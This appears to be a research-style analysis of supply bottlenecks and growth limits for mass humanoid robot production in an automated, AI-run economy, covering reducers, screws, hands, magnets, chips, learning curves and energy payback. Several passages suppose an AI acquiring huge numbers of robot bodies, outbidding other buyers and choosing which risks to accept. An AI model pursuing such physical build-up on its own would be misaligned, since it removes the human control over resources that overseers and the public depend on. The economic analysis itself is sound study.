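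Some joints use a screw instead of a reducer to turn the motor's rotation into a push or pull. A ball screw has steel balls between the threaded shaft and the nut, while a planetary roller screw has threaded rollers, which carry heavier loads. *A Dual-Cam Parallel Elastic Actuator with Shared Gas-Spring Compensation for Humanoid Ankles* (2026) describes an ankle with two ball screws and no reducers. Robot makers can therefore relieve a shortage of one precision part by using more of another.

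### Half a million humanoids

Denain and Rivière compared world production of each part with the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. Their robot has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and 2 million cycloidal ones, which gives the same limit twice:

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

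The world produces about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, which would be enough for a million humanoids if each used 12 of them among its 22 reducers of all kinds. The table shows how many humanoids a year could be built with current production of the other scarce parts, and how many times production would have to grow to supply 10 million or a billion humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids that current world output could supply | Growth needed for 10 million a year | Growth needed for a billion a year |
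|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times | 2,000 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times | 2,000 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times | 800 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8 times | 800 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7 times | 670 times |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4 times | 400 times |
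| Lead screws (plain threaded shafts) | 2,500,000 | 4 times | 400 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3 times | 270 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2 times | 220 times |

These ceilings assume that humanoid makers take every part the world produces, but at present they take very few. The 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 would have needed about 96,000 planetary reducers, or 3% of world output. Getting the rest would mean taking reducers from other buyers. Industrial robot arms use some of the same kinds of reducer, so a rush to build humanoids could slow production of the arms that help build them.

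The ceilings also depend on the design. Denain and Rivière say that humanoids have 20 to 40 reducers, so their example is near the bottom of the range. If each robot had 40 reducers in the same proportions, the ceiling would fall to 275,000 robots a year. The robot in *X2-N* has planetary gears in every joint on its list of actuators, or about 19 in all if it has a single waist joint. Planetary gear output would be enough for only about 160,000 such robots a year. But Denain and Rivière think the figures for screws, sensors and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about how many they make.

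Ending the shortage of reducers would not help for long unless suppliers of roller screws and servo motors expanded at the same time. The production limit set by servo motors is only nine times the limit set by reducers, or slightly more than three doublings. If humanoid production doubled every nine months, it would go from the reducer limit to the roller screw limit in 14 months and to the motor limit in 29.

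Others expect screws to run short before reducers. McKinsey rates both strain wave reducers and planetary roller screws as high-risk, but considers the risk for roller screws more acute because suppliers are few, waits are long and substitutes are limited. humanoid.guide (2026) puts roller screws at about 20% of the cost of a humanoid's parts and names thread grinding as the main limit on capacity through 2027–2028. The sources disagree partly because Denain and Rivière count what factories make now, while McKinsey also considers how hard it would be to make more. McKinsey thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale up than strain wave ones, even though their production ceiling is currently lower.

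Which part runs short first will therefore depend partly on which designs succeed. A shortage of roller screws would barely affect an industry that copied *X2-N*.

### Why suppliers can't expand overnight

A reducer's teeth must fit together to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, or the joint will have play in it. They also have to survive millions of loads, so manufacturers harden the steel by heating and cooling it, then grind the part to its final shape because hardening distorts it slightly. *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, by the robotics investor a16z, describes the precision needed for strain wave reducers as far beyond most machine shops. New suppliers also need measuring equipment, and their customers may test the parts for a long time before relying on them.

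Grinding is especially slow for screws, whose threads wind around a long shaft. Bezold and colleagues say that a shortage of high-precision grinding machines limits how fast makers can expand. The machines that make precision parts also contain precision screws, so a rush to build grinders would use up some of the same components that robots need.

Denain and Rivière nevertheless expect reducers to be much easier to scale up than chips. Reducer makers work to tolerances in micrometres instead of nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding aggressively and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese firms.

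Manufacturers are also looking for faster processes. At a conference in August 2026, the head of the German supplier Schaeffler in China said the company had switched from machining to stamping for one type of reducer, but that assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts (张, 2026, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*). Researchers at Xiangtan University are studying how to cut the threads of hardened ball screws on a lathe instead of grinding them (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research*). They are still trying to understand the process, so their work is weak evidence about factory output in the next few years.

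The clearest sign that supply can grow quickly is EYOU, a Shanghai company that makes complete robot joints. It sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*). At 22 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 45,000 humanoids, close to Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments this year. But the million is EYOU's own forecast, and many of the joints may go into other machines. A single supplier can also grow tenfold by taking customers from its competitors, which the industry as a whole can't do.

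Estimates for the industry are lower. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts China's market for strain wave reducers at about 3.8 billion yuan ($570 million) in 2025 and 4.8 billion in 2026. At that rate, sales would double in about three years. Unit sales could be growing faster if prices are falling. The industry is also small compared with the companies that want humanoids, so a lack of money alone is unlikely to hold it back.

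### From millions to a billion

Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold rise by 2030 to be reasonable minimums, in line with suppliers' current plans. The fourfold rise would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. IDC expects 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, which would need 4.5 million planetary reducers, while a fourfold rise would bring output to 12 million. Without a demand shock, reducers might never run seriously short.

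A shortage is more likely if humanoid production keeps doubling every nine months, which would use up all of today's output of planetary components around the end of 2028. Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics*, an investors' newsletter, forecasts that humanoid makers will need more strain wave reducers in 2028 than the world can now produce. Both dates are based on current supply, so the expansion already planned would push them back.

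Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If the shock came at the end of 2027, output would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 each year for three years. American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year in the Second World War. The lower rate looks realistic for an industry with unlimited orders, but the upper rate would require reducer output to grow faster than wartime fighter production did.

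The ceilings ignore other buyers, but this matters less as output grows. If other buyers kept buying 3 million planetary reducers a year, humanoid makers would get none of today's supply. After a tenfold expansion, humanoid makers would get 27 million, enough for 4.5 million robots, compared with a ceiling of 5 million.

Todd's billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world now makes. To reach that in five years, output would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 every year. Of the wartime cases, only synthetic rubber grew that fast, and it started from almost nothing. If reducer makers sustained the growth that Denain and Rivière expect after a shock, they would take 7 to 10 years to supply a billion robots a year. A superintelligence might do better, and new designs could avoid some of the scarce parts. But producing a billion robots within a year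 or two would require joints very different from today's.

Car-parts suppliers could provide some of the extra capacity. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, told Tao and Zhang that roughly 70% of the car industry's capabilities could transfer to robots. A company in Wuxi that forges car parts already makes housings for EYOU's joints. But housings are among the easier parts to make, and the remaining 30% may include the ability to make the gears and screws that are hardest to produce.

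### Hands

The simple robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation does not have very dexterous hands. They say Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, but this appears to be the total for both. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body and 50 in the hands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites patent analyses that put 25 in each forearm, where they pull on the fingers through tendons.

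Hands can more than double the number of actuators in a robot. The table assumes a body like that of Optimus.

| Hands | Actuators in both hands | Actuators in the whole robot | Actuators for 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple grippers, one motor each | 2 | 30 | 300 million |
| Six-motor hands | 12 | 40 | 400 million |
| Twenty-motor hands | 40 | 68 | 680 million |
| Optimus hands | 50 | 78 | 780 million |

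The extra actuators are also very small. Pei reports that a dexterous hand typically contains 16 to 20 motors, each 6 to 8 millimetres across, and that a few European companies lead the market for these motors. Chinese versions cost 30–40% as much but are still worse at the smallest sizes. Fingers also need tiny reducers, and Denain and Rivière doubt that factories making larger strain wave reducers could easily switch to making them.

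Few dexterous hands are made today. Pei cites market estimates of 19,200 sold in China in 2025, 70,200 expected in 2026 and 430,000 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be enough for 215,000 two-handed humanoids, less than a third of the number that IDC expects manufacturers to ship that year. These figures are not audited, and they may leave out hands that robot makers build for themselves.

Hands also wear out quickly. Leading products are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day, so a hand would last one to two months at that rate. Pei cautions that this doesn't establish how often a hand would need replacing, since the rated life may assume lighter loads or count failures differently. Hands could fail sooner under heavier loads, because companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

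Dexterous hands could be the first part to limit how much useful work robots do, even while reducers limit the number of robots. If a pair of hands lasted two months, a million working humanoids would need 12 million replacement hands a year, about 170 times the number China is expected to buy in 2026. Factories would then make most of their hands for existing robots instead of new ones.

Many jobs don't require such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing can often be done with less dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Software can make up for some missing hardware. Pei reports that a six-motor hand can cost about $930, compared with about $6,500 for one with 22 independently driven joints. But in a study of 1,827 factory procedures, Xiaomi found that hands with 17 to 21 independent movements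 held objects securely 15–38% more often on average than hands with 6 to 15. Xiaomi was designing its own 21-movement hand, so the study isn't neutral, but it suggests that robots with cheap hands couldn't do some factory work.

An AI that needed robots quickly would probably give most of them grippers and keep dexterous hands for jobs like wiring and fine assembly.

### Batteries

Humanoid makers are unlikely to run short of batteries for a long time. Suppose each robot carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. Ten million robots would need

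10 million × 2 kWh = 20 million kWh

or 1% of the roughly 2 billion kWh that Denain and Rivière say the world makes each year. A billion robots would need 2 billion kWh, the entire world output. That would be a serious problem for car makers, but battery output would only have to double, while planetary reducer output would have to grow 2,000-fold.

The calculation may allow too few batteries per robot. A 2 kWh battery would last less than seven hours at the 0.3 kW Todd assumes and two hours at the 1 kW Binder assumes. Bezold and colleagues say that current lithium-ion batteries can't reliably power a humanoid through a full factory shift without a recharge or a swap, and UBTECH already sells a model that changes its own battery. With one spare each, 10 million robots would need 2% of world battery output. A robot that stays at one workstation could run from a cable instead.

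### Magnets and where the suppliers are

Nearly all motors in humanoid robots contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, mainly neodymium. The weight of a robot's actuators gives a rough upper limit on the weight of its magnets. By the count used above, the 19 actuators in *X2-N* weigh about 13 kg. If magnets made up as much as a tenth of that, each robot would need 1.3 kg of them. Ten million robots would then need 13,000 tonnes, and a billion would need 1.3 million tonnes.

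Access to magnets is a more immediate problem than total supply. McKinsey reports that China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining, and that Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production. Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025. At 1.3 kg per robot, their magnets would have weighed less than a tonne in total, so the world can't have run out. China's export licensing is a more likely cause.

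Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that these rules remain in force and cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to magnets to keep them strong when hot. Humanoid joints run hot, so robot makers may find these two metals hard to give up.

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. The suspended rules would cover five more rare earths, some processing technology, some battery materials, and goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by just two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

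None of this would stop a company from building robots in China, where other suppliers are nearby. The founder of EngineAI told Tao and Zhang that the company could buy about 80% of its core components within 10 kilometres of its base in Shenzhen, and EYOU says makers in the Yangtze River Delta can source nearly every part of a joint within China. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and adds that even components labelled American depend heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

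China does not dominate the supply of every part. According to a16z, the Japanese company Sumitomo and the German-Japanese company Harmonic Drive together held 95% of the market for strain wave reducers before Chinese competitors grew in the last few years. McKinsey lists the Swedish company SKF among the main makers of roller screws. It also names a small group of specialists in six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction. Each sensor needs careful calibration, and suppliers have automated little of this work.

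A country that wanted to build humanoids entirely from its own parts would therefore have to create several industries at once. Governments may force companies to try. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) reports that the United States added Unitree to a list of "Chinese Military Companies" in June 2026. If the United States and China stopped trading with each other, China would lose some precision parts, while American makers would lose magnets and most of their cheap components. China would probably recover sooner, since its companies already make some version of almost every part.

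### Chips

A humanoid needs an onboard computer to coordinate its joints and keep its balance. Most makers buy standard modules, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, while Tesla uses a version of the computer in its cars. McKinsey expects difficulties with these systems because nobody sells a complete, safety-certified controller for humanoids, not because chips are scarce.

humanoid.guide forecasts that chips will rise from 5% to 24% of the cost of a robot's parts by 2045, while the total cost of those parts falls by 77%. If so, the chips in each robot would cost about the same as they do now, and the other parts would become more than 80% cheaper.

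The AI that directs a robot may need far more computing power than the robot's body can carry. Binder's central estimate is that a data-centre server with eight advanced AI chips could run about 30 robots at once. At that rate, ten million robots working around the clock would need about 2.7 million chips, and a billion would need about 270 million. These totals are as uncertain as Binder's estimate.

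The online discussion of Binder's calculation included a dispute over whether chipmaking could hold back the whole automated economy. One reader suspected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year would be harder than doubling anything else, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion likely. Binder replied that chip factories would be only a small part of the capital the economy needed, even if computing were much more expensive than expected, and that if they took a long time to build, the economy could start more of them earlier.

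The reader replied that extra spending might not be enough in such a complex industry, and that the shortage could come after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder remained sceptical, but he had not examined chips in detail and acknowledged that his model might miss the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry.

The reader's objection is stronger than the small cost of chips suggests. As with mines, a three-year construction time would mean that chipmakers had to start building factories for eight times current needs. Money could pay for the buildings, but the factories also need machines that only a few companies know how to make, and those companies would have to grow eightfold first. Reducer makers have a similar but milder problem with grinders.

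However, if the doublings followed Binder's estimates for energy output, the fourth would come about eight years after the transition began, when his model already has hundreds of millions of robots. A chip shortage that late could slow growth into the billions, but it would not prevent an AI from acquiring a very large number of bodies.

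## Whether AI-directed design could shorten the doubling time

Most of the estimates so far assume that technology doesn't improve. Binder's one-year doubling time assumes 2017 production methods, and Denain and Rivière's forecast assumes today's designs and ordinary managers. An AI able to run an economy of robots would presumably also be good at engineering. Binder expects new production methods to make an automated economy grow considerably faster, and expects that within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and develop technology of their own.

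AI could improve robots, improve how factories make everything else, and shorten the time it takes to build a factory. Better robots would do little for long-run growth because robots are a small part of the economy's capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that even free robots and computing would shorten the doubling time by only about three weeks.

Robot design matters more in the early years, when parts for the joints are scarce. A humanoid that needed half as many planetary and cycloidal reducers would raise the ceiling on production from 500,000 a year to a million. That increase equals nine months of growth on the trend that Denain and Rivière assume before a demand shock. After that, faster growth would have to come mainly from better production methods and shorter building times.

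### Better use of known methods

Binder has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow using only methods that exist now or that American industry used in the past. The baseline is a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of 12 months. It assumes 2017 methods, plants running at emergency levels, $30,000 robots, and factories built about as fast as anyone has shown to be possible.

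The most certain gain comes from no longer building things that only people need. A mining company's accounts, for example, include its workers' lunches, its managers' offices and its payroll software. Binder went through the tables row by row and removed such items, including all offices and shops. Leaving out toilets, locker rooms and car parks cuts the cost of factory buildings by 10%, and leaving out cabs and dashboards does the same for vehicles. This raises growth to 0.88 a year, for a doubling time of nine and a half months. Offices, owned or rented, account for the largest savings.

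Binder is more confident about this gain than about any other, although some of the cuts are rough estimates. An AI-run company would still need to audit its accounts and decide where to invest, so Binder had to guess how much legal, accounting and consulting work exists only to manage people. The gain also arrives late, because a plant that needs even one human technician on each shift still needs a toilet, lighting and parking.

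Running every plant as well as the best ones would help less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things an AI could supply, such as better management, research, computing and skills. The rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. That leaves an improvement of about 12% in manufacturing, and Binder assumes 10% elsewhere. About half of the improvement probably comes from saving labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap.

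The threefold gain in *The industrial explosion* is much larger than Binder's figure because it counts the whole gap between top firms and the average. Binder's figure is better supported for plants that copy the best existing practice. Neither figure measures how far an AI could surpass today's best plants, which we can't infer from data on human managers.

### Machines that wear out sooner

Companies now build machines to last because interest rates are low. At 5%, it makes sense to pay more for a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubled every year, total output would grow a billionfold over those 30 years, so the machine's contribution would be negligible relative to the economy for nearly all of its life. It would be better to build a cheaper machine and invest the rest of the money elsewhere.

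The trade-off can be put in a formula. Suppose a cheaper design divides the capital *K* needed for each unit of yearly output by a factor *φ*, but multiplies the yearly cost of wear by *φ*^*α*. The yearly cost of using the capital is then

cost = *rK*/*φ* + *δKφ*^*α*

where *r* is the return that the money could earn elsewhere and *δ* is the share of the original machine that wears out each year. If companies have already chosen the cheapest design for a return of 5%, then *α* = 0.05/*δ*, and the best design at a higher return has

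*φ* = (*r*/0.05)^(1/(*α* + 1))

A building that lasts 30 years has a *δ* of about 0.033 and an *α* of 1.5. If *r* rises to 0.68, the best *φ* is 2.8. The ideal building would cost about a third as much and last just over two years.

Binder regards results like this as very unrealistic because they apply the formula far outside the range of its data. A foundation has to carry its load however soon the owner plans to abandon it, and a power line needs enough metal to carry its current. Binder therefore also limited the saving for each kind of capital good. The limits came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which listed each good's main components and judged which had room for redesign, without using measurements. Savings at these limits would raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year, with about half of the gain coming from cheaper non-residential buildings. Binder thinks these limits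 may be too generous, and that a uniform saving of 10% is probably too cautious.

### More robots and less machinery

Today's factories use a lot of machinery because wages are high. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage, so many industries could save capital by using simpler equipment and more robot labour.

How far factories could replace machinery with cheap labour depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when prices change. At zero, a factory always needs machinery and labour in the same proportions, so cheaper labour would not change the mix. At 0.5, if the price of labour fell to 8% of its old level and the price of machinery stayed the same, the factory would use about three and a half times as much labour for each unit of machinery. In Binder's central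 calculation, the typical industry more than doubles its robots and computing and more than halves its other machinery per unit of output.

This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because economists estimated the elasticity from small differences in wages, and nobody has observed what factories do when labour becomes twelve times cheaper. The direction still matters for estimates of robot numbers, because replacing ordinary machinery with robots would put more robots into each dollar's worth of industry. It would also worsen the shortage of reducers and screws, since robots are full of precision joints.

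### Reviving the methods of 1947

Binder applied the same growth calculation to US government tables going back to 1947 and found that American industry's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Over those seven decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, a mill with fifty robots and little other equipment can be a better investment than a modern mill with five operators and far more equipment.

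Binder then let a computer choose the best method for each product from five years: 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades. Each method also requires inputs from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 construction methods and legal services. Robots and computers are the exception and always come from the 2017 economy, because the earlier economies could not make them. The computer chose methods from the oldest tables for most of the heavy materials and from 1987 for most of the machinery.

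The comparison is most reliable for products measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours in the tables. If only these products were made with older methods, and the things that only people need were left out, the economy would grow by 1.12 a year. Binder has less confidence in comparisons that rely on inflation-adjusted prices, since a machine tool of 1987 and one of 2017 may differ in ways the adjustment misses. The package rule works in the other direction, because a real engineer could combine an old furnace with a modern building.

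| Methods used | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with older methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes: nothing for people, better management, cheaper machines, more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, nothing for people, better management, cheaper machines | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

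The last row leaves out the separate allowance for more labour because the older methods already include it. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Doubling in eight months requires little more than removing offices and reviving some well-documented methods. Getting near four months requires almost every uncertain assumption to prove favourable, including the limits that Claude supplied.

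These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything. With the saving behaviour that Binder assumed earlier, the doubling time rises from four to eight months to roughly seven to fourteen. Energy constraints could slow growth even more. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy with no facilities for people and no construction delays could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy supply, but only 0.48 if it gave up fossil fuels and relied on today's solar panels. In that case, better methods elsewhere would be of limited use until the panels improved.

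### Why slow construction blunts better design

The table above already assumes very fast construction. To see how much depends on this, take an economy with one kind of capital, *K*, which produces new capital at a rate *a* per year. If the new capital takes a time *L* to install, the machines that start work today came from the capital that existed *L* years ago:

d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*)

Suppose the economy grows steadily, so that *K* is proportional to e^(*gt*). Substituting this and cancelling the common factor gives

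*g* = *a*e^(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given lag slows an economy more when it is growing faster. With *a* = 0.8 and a lag of three months, for example, the solution is *g* = 0.68, since the right-hand side is then 0.8 × e^(−0.17), or about 0.68. The next table gives the solution for each successive doubling of *a* through better design.

| Yearly output of new capital per unit of capital (*a*) | Doubling time with no lag | With a three-month lag | With a two-year lag |
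|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 12.3 months | 22 months |
| 1.6 | 5.2 months | 7.0 months | 15 months |
| 3.2 | 2.6 months | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| 6.4 | 1.3 months | 2.8 months | 9 months |

An eightfold improvement in design shortens the doubling time eightfold if there is no lag, about four and a half times with a three-month lag, and two and a half times with a two-year lag. In general, a 1% rise in *a* raises growth *g* by 1/(1 + *gL*) per cent, while a 1% cut in the lag *L* raises it by *gL*/(1 + *gL*) per cent. Faster building therefore helps more than better design once *gL* exceeds one, which happens when the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times. For example, with a two-year lag, an economy with *a* = 3.2 would gain more by halving the lag than by doubling *a*.

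Binder's full calculation shows the same effect. Without lags, removing the things that only people need raises growth from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, a gain of 46%. With short lags, the same change raises it from 0.68 to 0.88, a gain of 29%. The simple equation predicts this fairly well. An average lag of a little under three months accounts for the fall from 0.79 to 0.68 and would lower 1.15 to about 0.94, compared with 0.88 in the full calculation.

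Whether three months is realistic depends mostly on buildings. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if equipment takes five weeks, lengthening the lag for structures from three months to two years cuts growth with 2017 methods from 0.70 to 0.48 a year. Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and thinks robot crews working day and night could finish large plants in three to six months. The average lag would be about half that, because builders commit materials gradually throughout construction.

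But the Shanghai plant took years to reach its later output, and the production it lost was equivalent to opening at full output about a year and a half late. Some of the later rise probably came from additions to the plant, so an AI might do much better. If robot factories took as long to reach full output, though, the two-year column would be more accurate than the three-month one.

Binder allows separate time for commissioning in 19 industries, mainly heavy ones such as metals, chemicals, cement, chipmaking and power generation, and assumes that AI would cut that time to about a third. Some steps are hard to speed up. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a wafer of advanced chips now takes about 90 days to make.

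The estimate also leaves out waiting lists. Binder counts only the three months or so it takes to make a large power transformer, although customers wait years for one. Leaving out the wait is correct for an economy already growing at its maximum rate, where transformer makers have expanded along with everyone else, but too optimistic for the first few years of a build-up, when an AI would have to join the queue, outbid the customers ahead of it or build its own transformer factory.

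### How learning would speed up growth

Binder's estimate describes a one-time switch to better methods. If factories kept improving as they built more, the doubling time would keep falling. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. They looked at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved, and concluded that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The last column below converts their figures into the fall in cost with each doubling.

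| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 | 50% |

Three doublings is a sensible middle value. It corresponds to a fall of 21% per doubling, close to the 20% Todd assumed for humanoids. They also list Moore's law, the long improvement in computer chips, for which the figure is only a fifth of a doubling, but treat it as an outlier.

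Suppose the first doubling takes a year and every three doublings halve the time. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

The formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years. It would do so after two years if the doubling time halved with every doubling, and after ten if it halved with every five. If the improvement were spread evenly, so that each doubling took 79% as long as the one before, the six years would fall to just under five.

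No real economy could follow this path to the end. After five and a quarter years it would be doubling every six or seven weeks, and soon afterwards faster than concrete hardens. The lag equation is more realistic. The next table lets *a* double after every three doublings of the fleet, as before, but keeps the construction lag fixed. In each case the first doubling takes a year.

| Size of the fleet | Years with no lag | Years with a three-month lag | Years with a one-year lag |
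|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 times | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 512 times | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 4,096 times | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 |

With any fixed lag, growth still speeds up but no longer becomes infinite at a particular date. The lag makes little difference for most of the period that matters here. Going from 8 million humanoids to a billion takes seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year. Learning would shorten this to about five years if the lag were three months, or five and a half if it were a year. These figures assume that the economy has already reached yearly doubling, which on Binder's estimates would itself take several years.

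Even this may overstate the effect, because the cost of the whole capital stock has to halve, not just the cost of robots. Robot makers' experience doubles quickly because their product is new, while steelmakers already have more than a century of experience. If an industry's output has long grown by 3% a year, everything it has ever made equals about 33 years of current output. If its output then started doubling every year, its cumulative production would take more than four and a half years to double once, and output would have risen 24-fold by then. On a learning curve, steel, concrete and machine tools would therefore hardly become cheaper in the years when robots were improving fastest.

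An AI might learn more from each unit than human engineers do, in which case past learning curves would underestimate how fast costs fall. But costs can't keep halving forever, since every machine needs a minimum amount of material and energy. Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings is best read as a guide to the first few halvings.

### Evidence that AI can design machines and factories

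Little public evidence shows AI measurably improving robot hardware or factories. The clearest gains so far are in control, such as the Xiaomi humanoid's better success rate at fitting nuts, and they don't show whether an AI could design a cheaper robot or a faster production line. Researchers who built cycloidal actuators for legged robots in 2024 used machine learning to estimate joint torque, but people designed the gears.

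AI did some of the engineering in Binder's own research. Claude judged how much cheaper and less durable each kind of capital good could become, and a version of Claude helped design a short-lived solar power system. Both are calculations, and nobody has built and tested the cheaper machines or the solar power system.

Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for more studies of this kind, in which engineers work out what known physics would allow and state what help they expect from AI. Epoch's researchers could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy, and there is apparently nothing similar for a robot joint or a robot factory. One reason, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than power plants or mines, so their limits are harder to work out from first principles.

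AI has done much more in software research than in hardware, where improvements take longer to put into use. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could accelerate AI progress, even if the supply of hardware stayed fixed. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its existing computers at once, whereas a better gearbox needs new tooling, then a factory, and improves only the robots built afterwards. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years.

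Economists disagree about how much equipment limits research. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Phil Trammell describes models in which research depends only on spending on equipment, so automating every researcher would have no effect on progress. Trammell considers this too extreme and, if forced to choose, prefers the model associated with Charles Jones, in which more researchers produce faster progress. But that model has no firm limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so taken literally, it implies that an AI company could make progress as fast as it liked by running enough copies of its AI.

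Physical development falls between the two. Suppose a new actuator takes four months to design, three to prototype and five to test. An AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from twelve months to eight, making development 1.5 times as fast. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same weak-links argument to whole economies.

More AI researchers could help with the remaining eight months by simulating thousands of designs and building only the best, or by testing hundreds of prototypes side by side if they had the workshops to make them. They can't easily shorten a durability test, however. A test rig that closes a robot hand every two seconds needs a week to reach 300,000 grasps, the low end of what leading hands can survive. Running a hundred rigs would show how much the hands vary, but each would still take a week. Engineers can speed up wear with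 heavier loads or higher temperatures, at the risk of causing failures that would never occur in normal use.

Testing matters less for the gains at the top of Binder's list. Leaving offices out of a factory requires no laboratory work, and the steel mills of 1947 are known to have worked. New machines, joints and materials depend much more on testing.

A large fleet would eventually do much of the testing itself. A million robots at work accumulate more than 2,700 years of use in a day, so common faults would show up almost immediately, though faults that develop slowly would not. If a fleet doubled every six months, it would be 16 times larger by the time its first robots were two years old, and a flaw that took two years to appear could be in nearly all of them. An AI could accept that risk for machines it meant to scrap within a year. It would have to be more careful with power stations,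 chip factories and anything else that the rest of the economy could not quickly replace.

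## How short a doubling time physics allows

Binder estimates that known production methods would let an automated economy double every four to eight months. With far better engineering, the remaining physical limits would be the energy needed to make machines and power stations, the ore and fuel in the ground, and the speed at which a machine can work. Binder has calculated the energy limit in detail. Estimates for complete self-copying machines are much rougher and come from comparisons with living things or from scaling down a machine shop.

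### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose an economy spends all its energy on building more power stations, and everything else is free. If it has a power supply *P*, and each additional watt takes *E* joules to build, then

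*E* × d*P*/d*t* = *P*

so the power supply grows at a rate of 1/*E*. Joules per watt are seconds, so *E* is the payback time. The economy can't keep doubling faster than every 0.693 payback times, or about once a week if payback takes ten days. A small robot economy could beat this limit for a while by buying electricity from the existing grid, but not once it needed more than the grid could spare.

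Binder calculated payback times for many industries from the American production tables, assuming emergency plant use and no facilities for people. An industry's payback time is how long its plants take to make enough of their own product to build a second set of plants, including what their suppliers use.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy supply | Payback time with everything electric and today's solar panels |
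|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
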